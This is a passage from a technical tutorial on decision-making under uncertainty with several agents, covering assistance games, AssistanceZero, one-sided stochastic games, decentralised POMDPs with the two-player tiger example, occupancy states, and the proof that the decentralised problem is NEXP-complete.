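| 2 | 27 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times as fast, although it reduced the number of actions by a factor of only 27. Extra ingredients were harder to handle than extra recipes because they add actions for both players. With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

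For larger versions, Malik and colleagues put the same update into POMCP, which estimates the value of plans by simulating many random futures. With four ingredients and four recipes, 30,000 simulations gave an average value of 0.63 with the modified update and 0.43 without it. With six or seven ingredients, only the modified version solved the game in that many simulations. The largest game they solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

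### Actions that teach

The solutions differ from what the human would do alone. In one game, a sandwich needs one meat and two breads, and soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The robot starts by adding meat, which both recipes need.

The comparison method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the human ignores what the robot needs to learn. If he wants soup, he picks any of the three ingredients at random, and if he wants a sandwich, he picks meat or bread. If he picks bread, the robot's probability that he wants soup falls only from 0.5 to 0.4, because he picks bread with probability 1/3 when he wants soup and 1/2 when he wants a sandwich.

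In the optimal solution of the assistance game, the human adds tomatoes if he wants soup and does nothing if he wants a sandwich, so the robot can identify the recipe after one step. Waiting doesn't delay the sandwich, because they can add both slices of bread at the next step. In tests with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, this approach always produced the right dish, while the comparison method failed up to half the time.

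Adding bread for the sandwich would have worked equally well, provided the robot understood that soup meant tomatoes. The human therefore has to know which convention the robot has adopted, the same difficulty the two box-pushing robots had. Malik and colleagues tested their approach with people and found some encouraging signs that people do teach a robot this way, but they describe the study as very preliminary.

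### When the human makes mistakes

The modified update also works if the human doesn't always choose the best action. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over his actions, weighted by the probability that he picks each one given their Q values. This covers the softmax rule, which Malik and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, and any other model in which his choices depend only on these Q values.

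However, the optimality proof assumes a perfectly rational human. Improving a later plan then never lowers the value of an earlier one, so the algorithm can safely discard inferior later plans. Discarding them can be a mistake if the human is imperfect. In the earlier 3-or-1 example, the leader should plan to take 0 in the second state, but the algorithm discards that plan because taking 1 is better once the players reach that state.

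In simulations, whether the human taught the robot mattered more than whether the human was rational. With three ingredients and four recipes, humans who taught got the right dish more than 90 percent of the time, even when they followed the softmax rule. Humans who acted as if they were alone got it about 70 percent of the time if they were rational and about 40 percent if they were not. These figures are averages over robots trained with different models of the human.

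### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft, a much larger problem than the cooking game with six recipes. Only the human knows what the finished house should look like. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each containing one of ten block types (including air), and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each player has more than 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

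No computer could store a probability for each house, let alone plan exactly for every belief. Laidlaw and colleagues simplify the problem by fixing the human's policy, using a model trained to imitate human players, and looking for the assistant's best response. This makes the human the leader and the assistant, which lacks information, the follower. The assistant's problem is a POMDP, as in poker, but it is far too large to solve exactly.

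The first attempt used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error, but it hardly helped. An assistant that is unsure of the goal usually lowers its expected reward by acting. For example, placing a block that has a 40 percent chance of being right has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The assistant therefore stopped building before it had learned to infer what the human wanted. Its rewards were also noisy because they included the results of the human's actions.

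AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with tree search, which simulates possible futures and explores the promising ones further. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the human's next actions and the rewards, and the search uses these predictions to choose actions while the goal is unknown. The table shows results with the simulated human over 1,000 rounds, using houses that were not used in training.

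| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the human did 21 percent less work and completed more of the house. Turning off the search during the test made no difference, so the network had apparently learned what the search found in training. In a study with real players, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions they took, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It also learned from corrections. When it built some walls too high and a player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

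These results don't show how close the assistant comes to a true best response, because nobody can compute the optimum. The method also doesn't search for the best pair of policies, unlike the modified Bellman update. The human model sees only the current state and the goal, so it can't adapt its teaching to what the assistant has already learned. In some problems, no optimal human policy has this form, although Laidlaw and colleagues justify the restriction by saying that one always does. Suppose there are four goals and the human can press one of two buttons at each step, with no effect on the state. Two presses can identify the goal if the human may choose a different button the second time. A policy that depends only on the state and the goal must use the same button, or the same random mixture, at both steps, so two presses aren't enough to identify the goal.

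### Opposite rewards with an informed follower

The leader could be a guard who doesn't know where the follower, a burglar, is. The burglar again sees everything, but unlike the human helping a robot, he wants to minimise the leader's reward. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for games of this kind. The burglar sees the state before each step, and then both players choose their actions simultaneously. Afterwards he learns what the guard did and observed, while she knows only her own actions and observations.

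In a one-step game, the burglar is in the left building with probability b and otherwise in the right one. The guard searches the left building with probability p. If the burglar stays, the guard catches him when she searches his building. If he runs to the other building, an alarm leads to his capture with probability 0.6 wherever she searches. She earns 1 for catching him.

If he is on the left, she catches him with probability p if he stays and 0.6 if he runs, and he chooses whichever is smaller. The same reasoning applies on the right, so her policy is worth

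b × min(p, 0.6) + (1 − b) × min(1 − p, 0.6)

For any fixed p, this is a straight line in b. The best choices are p = 0.6, which gives her 0.4 + 0.2b, and p = 0.4, which gives her 0.6 − 0.2b. Her optimal value is the larger of the two, so its graph is V-shaped. It is 0.6 when she knows where he is and 0.5 when he is equally likely to be in either building. At b = 0.8, she gets 0.56 by searching the left building 60 percent of the time. She would get only 0.48 by always searching it, because he would then stay put whenever he was on the right.

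In longer games, the guard's optimal value is also convex in her belief. The burglar sees the state before he acts, so he can choose his best reply for each starting state separately. The value of any fixed guard policy is therefore the average of its values from each starting state, weighted by her belief, which makes it linear in that belief. Her optimal value is the supremum of these linear functions, so it is convex.

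The value function also changes gradually enough to approximate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, discounted totals lie between 0 and 10. Horák and colleagues show that, in this case, shifting 0.1 of probability from one state to another changes the value by at most 1.

### Why her belief is enough

When only one player has hidden information, a belief about the state can play the role that the state plays in an ordinary MDP. The burglar knows the state, so the guard doesn't have to guess what he believes about it. He has also seen everything she has seen, so he can work out her belief. If both players had hidden information, each might need a belief about the other's belief, a belief about that belief, and so on. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2024) uses occupancy states, which also include the players' histories, and these reduce to beliefs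 when only one player has hidden information.

Unlike in a POMDP, the correct update to the guard's belief depends on the burglar's policy, which she can't observe. Suppose b is 0.8 and she searches the left building without catching him. If he always stays, he must be on the right, so the new probability that he is on the left is 0. If he always runs, he is now on the left only if he started on the right, so that probability is 0.2.

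The planner gets around this by storing what each of the guard's later policies guarantees from every state, however the burglar plays. Suppose she mixes her current actions with probabilities π₁(a₁), and for each action a₁ and observation o she has a later policy that guarantees α(s′; a₁, o) from state s′. From state s, she is then guaranteed

α(s) = min over a₂ of Σ over a₁ of π₁(a₁) × [R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ over o and s′ of T(o, s′ | s, a₁, a₂) × α(s′; a₁, o)]

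This closely resembles the modified Bellman update for assistance games, with the burglar's minimum in place of the human's maximum. The planner again avoids listing decision rules, since the informed follower chooses separately in each state. But the guard may need to randomise, so the planner has to choose her probabilities and her later policies together. A linear program does this, with one constraint for each pair of state and burglar action.

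Horák and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges to the optimal value. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in Shapley's method. The result doesn't depend on which player commits first.

### Solving larger games

Exact value iteration soon accumulates too many linear functions, so Horák and colleagues adapt heuristic search value iteration, a method for POMDPs. It keeps a lower bound and an upper bound on the optimal value. It simulates play from the initial belief toward beliefs where the gap between the bounds is still too large, then tightens the bounds there. It stops when the gap at the initial belief is below a chosen ε. This avoids having to decide exactly whether the value exceeds a target, which is undecidable.

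In tests on pursuit, patrolling and search games, the algorithm solved games with up to 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions. The bounds alone don't specify a strategy for the guard, so a second algorithm uses them to choose her actions during play and guarantees her at least the optimal value minus ε.

The guard's computed guarantee still holds if a real burglar knows less than the model assumes, because any policy he can follow with less information is also available to a fully informed burglar. If he knows much less, the guard may be able to do better with a different policy, which this method won't find.

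The method relies on discounting to make the distant future unimportant. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* removes discounting for games in which the uninformed player incurs a cost at every step until she reaches a target, while her informed opponent tries to maximize the total cost. Its algorithm also uses heuristic search, but applies it repeatedly to depth-limited versions of the game.

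### When actions give information away

In the model of Horák and colleagues, the guard never sees the burglar's actions directly. If she did, his actions might reveal what he knows, and he would have to weigh the immediate benefit of using his knowledge against what he would lose later by revealing it.

Suppose the burglar is now the leader. The game lasts two nights, and one of two shops has cash in its till, the same shop each night. The burglar knows which shop it is, and the guard considers both equally likely. Each night, the burglar enters one shop while the guard watches one. The burglar earns 1 by entering the shop with the cash while the guard is at the other. After the first night, the guard learns which shop the burglar entered.

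If the burglar commits to going for the cash on both nights, the first night is worth 0.5. The guard then knows where the cash is and watches that shop, so the second night is worth nothing. The burglar does better by choosing a shop at random on the first night, which is worth only 0.25 but reveals nothing. Going for the cash on the second night is then worth 0.5, for a total of 0.75.

Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study games in which players take turns and their actions are public. They prove that an equilibrium with commitment exists in the one-stage game and show how to compute it by linear programming. The main difficulty they identify in games with several stages is that an action can reveal private information, which lets the opponent earn more later.

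## Stating the problem when both players have private observations

The guard could plan with a belief about the state because the burglar had seen everything she had. That no longer works in a Dec-POMDP, where the players share a reward but each has private observations. The two box-pushing robots are an example if each sees only what is directly in front of it.

### The model

A two-player Dec-POMDP has these parts:

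- a finite set of states, and a starting belief b₀ that gives the probability of each
- a finite set of actions for each player
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)
- a finite set of private observations for each player, and an observation function Z(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂)
- a shared reward function R(s, a₁, a₂)
- a horizon of h steps

At each step both players act at once, the state changes, and each player receives one of the two observations. Neither sees the reward or the other's action or observation. As Oliehoek and Amato (2016) explain in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, a reward could reveal something about the state, so a modeller who wants the players to see the reward has to include it in their observations. Communication also has to be modelled through actions and observations. If one player can mark a blackboard and the other can see the mark, the model should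 include marking as an action and the mark as an observation.

The planner knows the whole model and computes both policies in advance. The players then separate, and each follows their own policy.

Because the players share a reward, the argument for the joint MDP still applies, and the leader's optimal best-response value is the value of the best pair of policies. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) prove in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that with a finite horizon at least one best pair is deterministic, so neither player needs to randomise.

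In the joint MDP, the planner could choose the two actions together in each state. Here the leader and the follower must each choose an action using only their own observations, and this restriction causes all the extra difficulty.

Bernstein and colleagues also define a special case, the decentralised MDP or Dec-MDP, in which the players' two current observations together determine the state. For example, the state might consist of the positions of two robots, each of which knows its own position exactly but not the other's. Despite the name, a player in a Dec-MDP usually doesn't see the state. If each player's own observation determined the state, the problem would be the joint MDP again.

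### Two players and a tiger

The standard small example is the two-player tiger problem, which Nair, Tambe and colleagues introduced in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003). Two players stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and treasure is behind the other, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either. Each player can listen, open the left door or open the right door.

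| What the players do | Shared reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |
| They open different doors | −100 |

If both players listen, the tiger stays where it is, and each hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. If either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and both players hear it on a random side, which gives them no information about where it is. The game then continues, and neither player notices the tiger, the treasure or the other player's open door.

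This is not a Dec-MDP, because the two sounds together do not determine where the tiger is. If both players hear the tiger on the left, it is there with probability 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. If they hear it on different sides, the probability is still 0.5.

### Policies as trees

A player following a deterministic policy needs to remember only their observations, because the policy and those observations determine their past actions. The policy is therefore a tree, with the first action at its root and a branch for each observation leading to the next action. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot that moves left, moves left again if it sees a wall on its right, and then stays put if it sees a wall on its left. Each player can follow their own tree without knowing where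 the other player is in theirs. With an infinite horizon the tree would be infinite, so Bernstein and colleagues use controllers with finite memory instead.

To evaluate a pair of trees, let h₁ and h₂ be the players' histories, and let a₁ and a₂ be the actions that the trees prescribe after them. Then

V(s, h₁, h₂) = R(s, a₁, a₂) + Σ over s′, o₁ and o₂ of T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) × Z(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂) × V(s′, h₁o₁, h₂o₂)

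Here h₁o₁ means the history h₁ followed by the observation o₁, and V is zero after the last step. There is no discounting. The value of the pair is the average of V over the starting states, before either player has observed anything.

Suppose both players listen once and then open the door away from the sound. The first step earns −2. The problem is symmetric, so we can assume that the tiger is on the left and work through the second step:

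| What the players hear | Probability | What they do | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hear left | 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 | Both open right | 20 |
| One hears left, one hears right | 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255 | Open different doors | −100 |
| Both hear right | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | Both open left | −50 |

The expected reward at the second step is 14.45 − 25.5 − 1.125 = −12.175, so the pair is worth −14.175. Listening twice is worth −4, and no two-step pair does better.

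If the players could tell each other what they had heard, they would open a door only when they had heard the same thing and would listen again otherwise. They would then earn 14.45 − 1.125 − 0.255 × 2 = 12.815 in the second step, for a total of 10.815. Keeping the sounds private lowers their total by almost 15.

The players can do better with a third step. The best plan is for each player to listen twice, open the door opposite the sounds if both came from the same side, and otherwise listen again. The same calculation, with more cases, gives a value of 5.19.

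### Why a private belief about the state is not enough

In a POMDP, a player can replace her history with a belief about the state. In the tiger problem, a player who has listened once and heard the tiger on the left, and who knows that the other player also listened, believes with probability 0.85 that it is on the left. If both players acted on that belief, they should open the right door together, which would earn 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5 on average. But the policy in which each player acts this way on her own belief is the one that earned −12.175. The figure of 9.5 doesn't include the cases in which the other player heard the tiger on the right and opens the left door.

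Even the probability of 0.85 depends on what her partner did. If he opened a door on the first step, the tiger has moved and the sound gives no information about its location, so the correct probability is 0.5. She cannot see his action, so she can interpret the sound only if she knows his policy.

Her best action also depends on what he is about to do. In every row of the table, both players listened on the first step and she heard the tiger on the left, so her belief that it is there is 0.85.

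| His plan for the second step | Her best action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always listen | Listen | −2 |
| Always open right | Open right | 9.5 |
| Always open left | Open left | −39.5 |
| Open the door away from what he hears | Listen | −7.5 |

In the third row she should open the door that probably hides the tiger, because he is going to open it anyway and the players lose less if they open it together. No rule that maps her belief about the tiger to an action could be right in all four rows.

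Nair and colleagues show what she needs to know if his policy is fixed. She can treat his observation history as part of the hidden state, which makes her problem an ordinary POMDP. In the tiger problem, her belief after hearing left then has four entries instead of two:

| | He heard left | He heard right |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Tiger on the right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

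His policy maps each of his possible histories to an action, so she can now predict what he will do. In the last row of the previous table, for example, she believes with probability 0.745 that he heard left, in which case he will open the right-hand door.

This method computes a best response, so the follower can also use it once the leader has committed. The leader can't use it to choose her commitment, because the belief is undefined until the other player's policy is specified. If she tried to predict that policy, she would face the endless regress of beliefs about beliefs.

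### The value of a history depends on the earlier policy

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that a planner who controls both policies cannot avoid this regress by using backward induction over pairs of histories. Before the last step, the optimal value of taking a given pair of actions after a given pair of histories is not well defined, because it depends on the policies the players followed earlier, including what they would have done in situations that did not arise.

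A small signalling game shows the problem. A coin lands heads with probability 0.4, and only the follower sees it. He presses a red or a blue button. The leader sees the colour and guesses how the coin landed, and both players earn 1 if she is right. Suppose the coin landed heads and he pressed red. How much can the players expect to earn from here?

If his rule was to press red for heads and blue for tails, she should guess heads after red, and they earn 1. If his rule was to press red whatever he saw, she learns nothing from the colour and should guess tails, which is right 60 percent of the time but wrong here, so they earn 0. The coin, the button and both players' observations are the same in both cases. The only difference is what he would have done if the coin had landed tails.

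This matters because she has to make the same guess in every situation that looks the same to her. The best guess depends on how likely each of those situations is, which his earlier rule determines. Backward induction computes the values of the later step before choosing the earlier rule, but here those values depend on the earlier rule.

Oliehoek and colleagues show that a planner who knew the values under an optimal pair of policies could recover the optimal decision rules one at a time, starting from the first step, because at each step she would already know the earlier rules. However, computing those values seems to require already knowing an optimal pair. Oliehoek and colleagues instead define the value as a function of both the history and the whole earlier joint policy. Backward induction works with that definition, but the planner has to carry it out for every possible earlier policy,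 which is little better than trying all the policies one by one.

### A planner who works with occupancy states

The planner needs to remember only the earlier policy's effect, an occupancy state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state and both players' histories. In the leader-follower games with different rewards, the planner had to keep a set of these distributions, one for each way the follower might have played. With a shared reward, the planner chooses both players' decision rules, so a single occupancy state is enough.

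*Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2016) calls the resulting problem an occupancy MDP. Its states are occupancy states, and its actions are pairs of decision rules δ = (δ₁, δ₂), where δ₁ gives the leader's action for each of her possible histories and δ₂ does the same for the follower. The planner works before play begins and never learns what either player observes.

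Let μ(s, h₁, h₂) be the probability that the state is s and the players' histories are h₁ and h₂. If the planner chooses δ, the next occupancy state μ′ is

μ′(s′, h₁o₁, h₂o₂) = Σ over s of μ(s, h₁, h₂) × T(s′ | s, δ₁(h₁), δ₂(h₂)) × Z(o₁, o₂ | s′, δ₁(h₁), δ₂(h₂))

The game itself is random, but this update is not. The same μ and δ always lead to the same μ′, because μ′ already contains every possible outcome with its probability. The expected reward for the step is

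ρ(μ, δ) = Σ over s, h₁ and h₂ of μ(s, h₁, h₂) × R(s, δ₁(h₁), δ₂(h₂))

Writing F(μ, δ) for the next occupancy state, the Bellman equation is

Vₜ(μ) = max over δ of [ρ(μ, δ) + γ Vₜ₊₁(F(μ, δ))]

with Vₕ = 0 after the last step and γ = 1 if there is no discounting. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, give the equation in this form. The value of the original problem is V₀ at the occupancy state in which both histories are empty and the probabilities of the states are those in b₀.

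In the signalling game, the rule "red for heads, blue for tails" leads to an occupancy state that gives probability 0.4 to heads with red and 0.6 to tails with blue. The rule "always red" gives 0.4 to heads with red and 0.6 to tails with red. The first distribution has value 1 and the second 0.6, so the planner chooses the first rule. Heads with red has the same probability in both, so the planner needs the rest of the distribution to determine what the leader should guess after red.

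### One occupancy state in the tiger problem

If both players listen on the first step, the occupancy state has eight entries:

| | Both hear left | She hears left, he hears right | She hears right, he hears left | Both hear right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.36125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.01125 |
| Tiger on the right | 0.01125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.36125 |

The top-left entry, for example, is 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85. Dividing the first two columns by their total of 0.5 gives the earlier table of her beliefs after hearing left.

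The planner can now evaluate any pair of decision rules for the second step without referring to the first. If each player opens the door away from the sound, both open the treasure door with probability 0.36125 + 0.36125 = 0.7225. They open different doors with probability 0.255 and both open the tiger's door with probability 0.0225. The expected reward is −12.175, as before. The best of the 81 pairs of rules for this step is for both players to listen whatever they heard, which earns −2.

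On the first step the planner can choose from nine pairs of actions, but they lead to only two different occupancy states. In eight of the pairs, at least one player opens a door. The tiger's position and both sounds then become random, so all eight entries of the occupancy state equal 0.125, regardless of who opened which door. Planning with occupancy states therefore takes less computation than planning with earlier policies, because the planner solves the problem that follows these eight pairs only once.

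With one step left, the players do best from either occupancy state by listening, which earns −2. Listening on the first step therefore gives a total of −4, while the best alternative, opening the same door together, gives 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 50 − 2 = −17. What the players have heard becomes valuable with two steps left, when the occupancy state in the table is worth 7.19 and the one with eight equal entries is worth −4, the same as starting again.

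### The shape of the value function

There are infinitely many occupancy states, but linearity makes them manageable, as it does for beliefs in a POMDP. If the players' remaining policies are fixed, each combination of state and histories has a fixed expected reward. The value of an occupancy state μ is the average of these rewards weighted by μ, so it is linear in μ. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (2023) proves this for each player's value separately, so the result holds even if the players have different rewards.

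With a finite horizon, there are finitely many deterministic policies for the remaining steps. The optimal value is the maximum of the corresponding linear functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex.

The simplest case is the tiger problem with one step to play and nothing heard yet. Both histories are empty, so the occupancy state is just the probability b that the tiger is on the left. Listening earns −2. Opening the right door together earns 20b − 50(1 − b) = 70b − 50, and opening the left door together earns 20 − 70b. No other choice is ever best, so

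V(b) = max(−2, 70b − 50, 20 − 70b)

The graph is flat in the middle and rises on both sides. The players should open a door once they are jointly more than 48/70, or about 69 percent, sure of where the tiger is. After one sound, each player is privately 85 percent sure, but they should still listen.

### When the players share some of what they know

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) presents a closely related method from control theory, for teams whose members share part of their histories at each step. The method imagines a coordinator who knows only the common information, meaning what every player knows. The coordinator chooses a prescription for each player, which is a rule that maps that player's private information to an action. Every player can work out the coordinator's choice from the common information, so no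 actual coordinator is needed during the game.

The decision rules that the planner gave the human in the assistance game were prescriptions of this kind. The human's goal was his private information, and all other information was common to both players.

The coordinator faces a POMDP whose hidden state combines the state of the game with the players' private information, and whose observations are the newly shared information. If the players share everything immediately, they have no private information left and the coordinator needs only a belief about the state of the game. This is the case worth 10.815 over two steps in the tiger problem. If they share nothing, the coordinator observes nothing and its belief is the occupancy state.

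Useful cases in between include players who share information after a delay or at regular intervals, for which *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) mentions earlier versions of the approach. Suppose the tiger players told each other every sound one step late. Each player's private information would then be only the latest sound, so the coordinator's belief would have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries however long the game lasted. Nayyar and colleagues point out that their dynamic program is simpler than that of the older "designer's approach", in which the planner uses nothing that the players learn during the game.

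### What the occupancy state costs

If the players don't share their observations, their private histories keep getting longer. A belief in a two-state POMDP consists of two probabilities at every step, but an occupancy state assigns a probability to every combination of a hidden state and the two players' histories. If each player can receive k different observations at each step, there are kᵗ observation histories per player after t steps, and the occupancy state has up to k²ᵗ entries for every hidden state.

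In the tiger problem this comes to 2 × 4ᵗ entries, which is 8 after one step, 32 after two, about two million after ten and about 2.2 trillion after twenty. After twenty steps, each player's decision rule has to specify an action for each of 1,048,576 histories, and applying the Bellman equation once requires finding the best pair of such rules.

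## Judging how hard the decentralised problem is

The most direct way to find the best pair of policies is to try every pair. In the tiger problem, each player has three actions and hears one of two sounds after each step. A deterministic policy for h steps is a tree with 2ʰ − 1 nodes, each holding one of the three actions, so each player has 3^(2ʰ − 1) such policies.

| Steps | Policies per player | Pairs of policies |
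|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 14 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10²⁹ |

A computer that evaluates a billion pairs per second would need a little over two days for four steps and about 12 trillion years for five.

The planner can do less work by listing only the leader's policies and computing the follower's best response to each. But the leader has three times as many policies for h + 1 steps as the two players have policy pairs for h steps, so this shortcut lets the planner handle only about one more step.

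A problem can have a huge number of policies and still be easy to solve. An MDP with 1,000 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic stationary policies, yet value iteration solves it quickly. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the Dec-POMDP problem is NEXP-complete, so no comparably fast method solves every Dec-POMDP. NEXP-complete means that the problem belongs to NEXP and that every other problem in NEXP can be translated into it.

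### Why the problem belongs to NEXP

NEXP allows proofs of exponential length. If some pair of policies earns at least K, the pair itself, written out as two trees, can serve as the proof. A program can check it by going through every combination of state and histories, computing its probability, and adding up the rewards weighted by probability. This takes exponential time because there are exponentially many combinations.

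The argument needs a limit on the horizon, and Bernstein and colleagues require the horizon to be smaller than the number of states. Without a limit, a short input could specify an enormous horizon. The number 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, but a policy tree for a million steps with two possible observations at each step has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ − 1 nodes, far more than exponential in the length of the input. The limit matters only for this half of the proof. Problems with longer horizons are at least as hard, and in 2002 Bernstein and colleagues described their exact complexity as open.

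### Turning a tiling puzzle into a team problem

For the other half, Bernstein and colleagues start from a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. It has an n × n board, a list of tile types, and rules about which types may sit side by side and which may sit one above the other. The top-left cell must hold a particular type. The question is whether the whole board can be filled without breaking a rule.

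The puzzle is hard because the input contains only n, not the board. For n = 1,024, the input is 11 binary digits long, but the board has over a million cells.

The translation turns the puzzle into an interrogation. The process draws two cells at random, tells the leader one and the follower the other, and asks each to name a tile type for their own cell. It then compares the answers. The reward is −1 if any of these conditions fails, and otherwise 0:

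- If the players got the same cell, they must name the same type.
- If the leader got the top-left cell, she must name the required type.
- If the leader's cell is immediately to the left of the follower's, the two types must obey the horizontal rule.
- If the leader's cell is immediately above the follower's, they must obey the vertical rule.

A player's policy must give an answer for every cell, so it amounts to a complete tiling of the board. The target K is 0.

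The translated problem also has to be small, and a state that recorded both cells would need n⁴ possible values, which is exponential in the length of the input. The process therefore draws the cells one binary digit at a time and drops each digit from the state once the relevant player has seen it. It draws a digit of the leader's column number and then the matching digit of the follower's, starting from the lowest digit. It then draws the row numbers in the same way.

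With this order, a small state is enough to determine how the cells are related. The follower's column is one to the right of the leader's if its number is one greater. Adding 1 to a binary number turns any 1s at the low end into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1, and leaves the other digits unchanged. The pairs of digits, with the leader's first, must therefore be (1, 0) zero or more times, then (0, 1) once, then equal. For columns 3 and 4, which are 011 and 100 in binary, the pairs from the low end are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The state only has to record whether the process is still in the run of (1, 0) pairs, has passed the (0, 1), or has produced a pair that breaks the pattern. Checking for equal cells is simpler, because every pair of digits must match. If the process drew one whole cell first, the state would have to store that cell until the process drew the other.

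The state also includes the number of digits drawn so far. The number of states grows only as a power of log n, and drawing the cells takes 4 log₂ n steps, or 40 for n = 1,024.

### Why a reward of zero requires a real tiling

If a valid tiling exists, the players can both memorise it before they separate. Their answers then pass every check and they earn 0.

Conversely, suppose a pair of policies earns 0 on average. No reward is positive, so the players can never receive −1. Every pair of cells can come up, so their answers must pass the checks for every pair. The check for equal cells forces the two players to use the same tiling, and the remaining checks force that tiling to obey the rules.

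For example, suppose a 2 × 2 board has black or white tiles, the top-left cell must be white, and neighbouring tiles must differ. The process tosses four coins to choose the leader's column, the follower's column, the leader's row and the follower's row. Each of the 16 results has probability 1/16, and the table shows five of them.

| Coins | Leader's cell | Follower's cell | What the answers must satisfy |
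|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | top left | top left | same colour, white |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | top left | top right | leader white, horizontal rule |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | top left | bottom left | leader white, vertical rule |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | top left | bottom right | leader white |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | top right | top left | nothing |

The last row involves no check because the leader's cell is to the right of the follower's. The mirror-image result covers that pair of cells. If both players answer from a chequerboard with white in the top-left corner, they always earn 0.

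If the vertical rule instead requires white above black in each column, no valid tiling exists, because the top-left tile is white, so the top-right tile must be black, and no tile may go below a black one. The players' best option is still the chequerboard, which fails only when the leader gets the top-right cell and the follower gets the bottom-right, giving an expected reward of −1/16.

The check for equal cells prevents the players from cheating. Suppose the leader always says "white" and the follower always says "black". These answers satisfy the horizontal, vertical and corner rules, even though the puzzle has no solution. They fail only when both players get the same cell, which happens a quarter of the time, so this plan earns −1/4.

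A single player who saw both cells would earn 0 here, because she could choose colours to suit each pair separately without committing to a tiling. Two separated players have to agree in advance on an answer for each cell. Bernstein and colleagues connect their result to a 1991 theorem by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, which uses separation in a similar way. The theorem shows that a polynomial-time checker can verify any yes answer in NEXP by questioning two all-powerful provers who can't talk to each other.

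### When the players can see the whole state between them

The state in this construction records how the two cells are related, but neither player knows this relation. The proof therefore does not cover Dec-MDPs, in which the players' observations together determine the state. For three players, Bernstein and colleagues easily fixed this by adding a player who sees the whole state but can't do anything. Adding such a player to a single-player POMDP gives a two-player Dec-MDP, which shows only that the two-player problem is PSPACE-hard. The 2000 paper left open whether it is also NEXP-hard.

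The 2002 journal version, which added Robert Givan as a fourth author, proves that it is. The difficulty is that the players have to see how their cells are related, but only after they choose their tiles. In the new construction, the players therefore choose their tiles first. Each player then repeats their cell, digit by digit, and the construction computes the relation from these digits where both players can see it.

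To stop players from lying about their cells to avoid a check, the process stores one digit of each player's cell at the start. If a player repeats that digit wrongly, the reward is −1. The process shows the stored digit to the other player, so the two players together still see the whole state, but the player being tested doesn't know which digit was stored. On a board with n = 1,024, each cell has 20 digits, so a lie about one digit has a 1 in 20 chance of being discovered, and any chance of discovery makes the expected reward negative.

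Each player now knows one digit of the other's cell. If the leader sees that this digit differs from her own, she knows the follower has a different cell, so she could safely depart from the agreed tiling. If it matches, he might have the same cell, so her answer must agree with what he would say there. These answers define a single tiling. Horizontal neighbours have the same row number and vertical neighbours the same column number, so neighbours always share a digit. Every rule about neighbours therefore applies in some case where both players must answer from that tiling.

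The two-player Dec-MDP is therefore also NEXP-complete under the same limit on the horizon. The players' combined observations would reveal the state, but this doesn't help in the worst case because the players have no way to combine them.

### What the proof rules out

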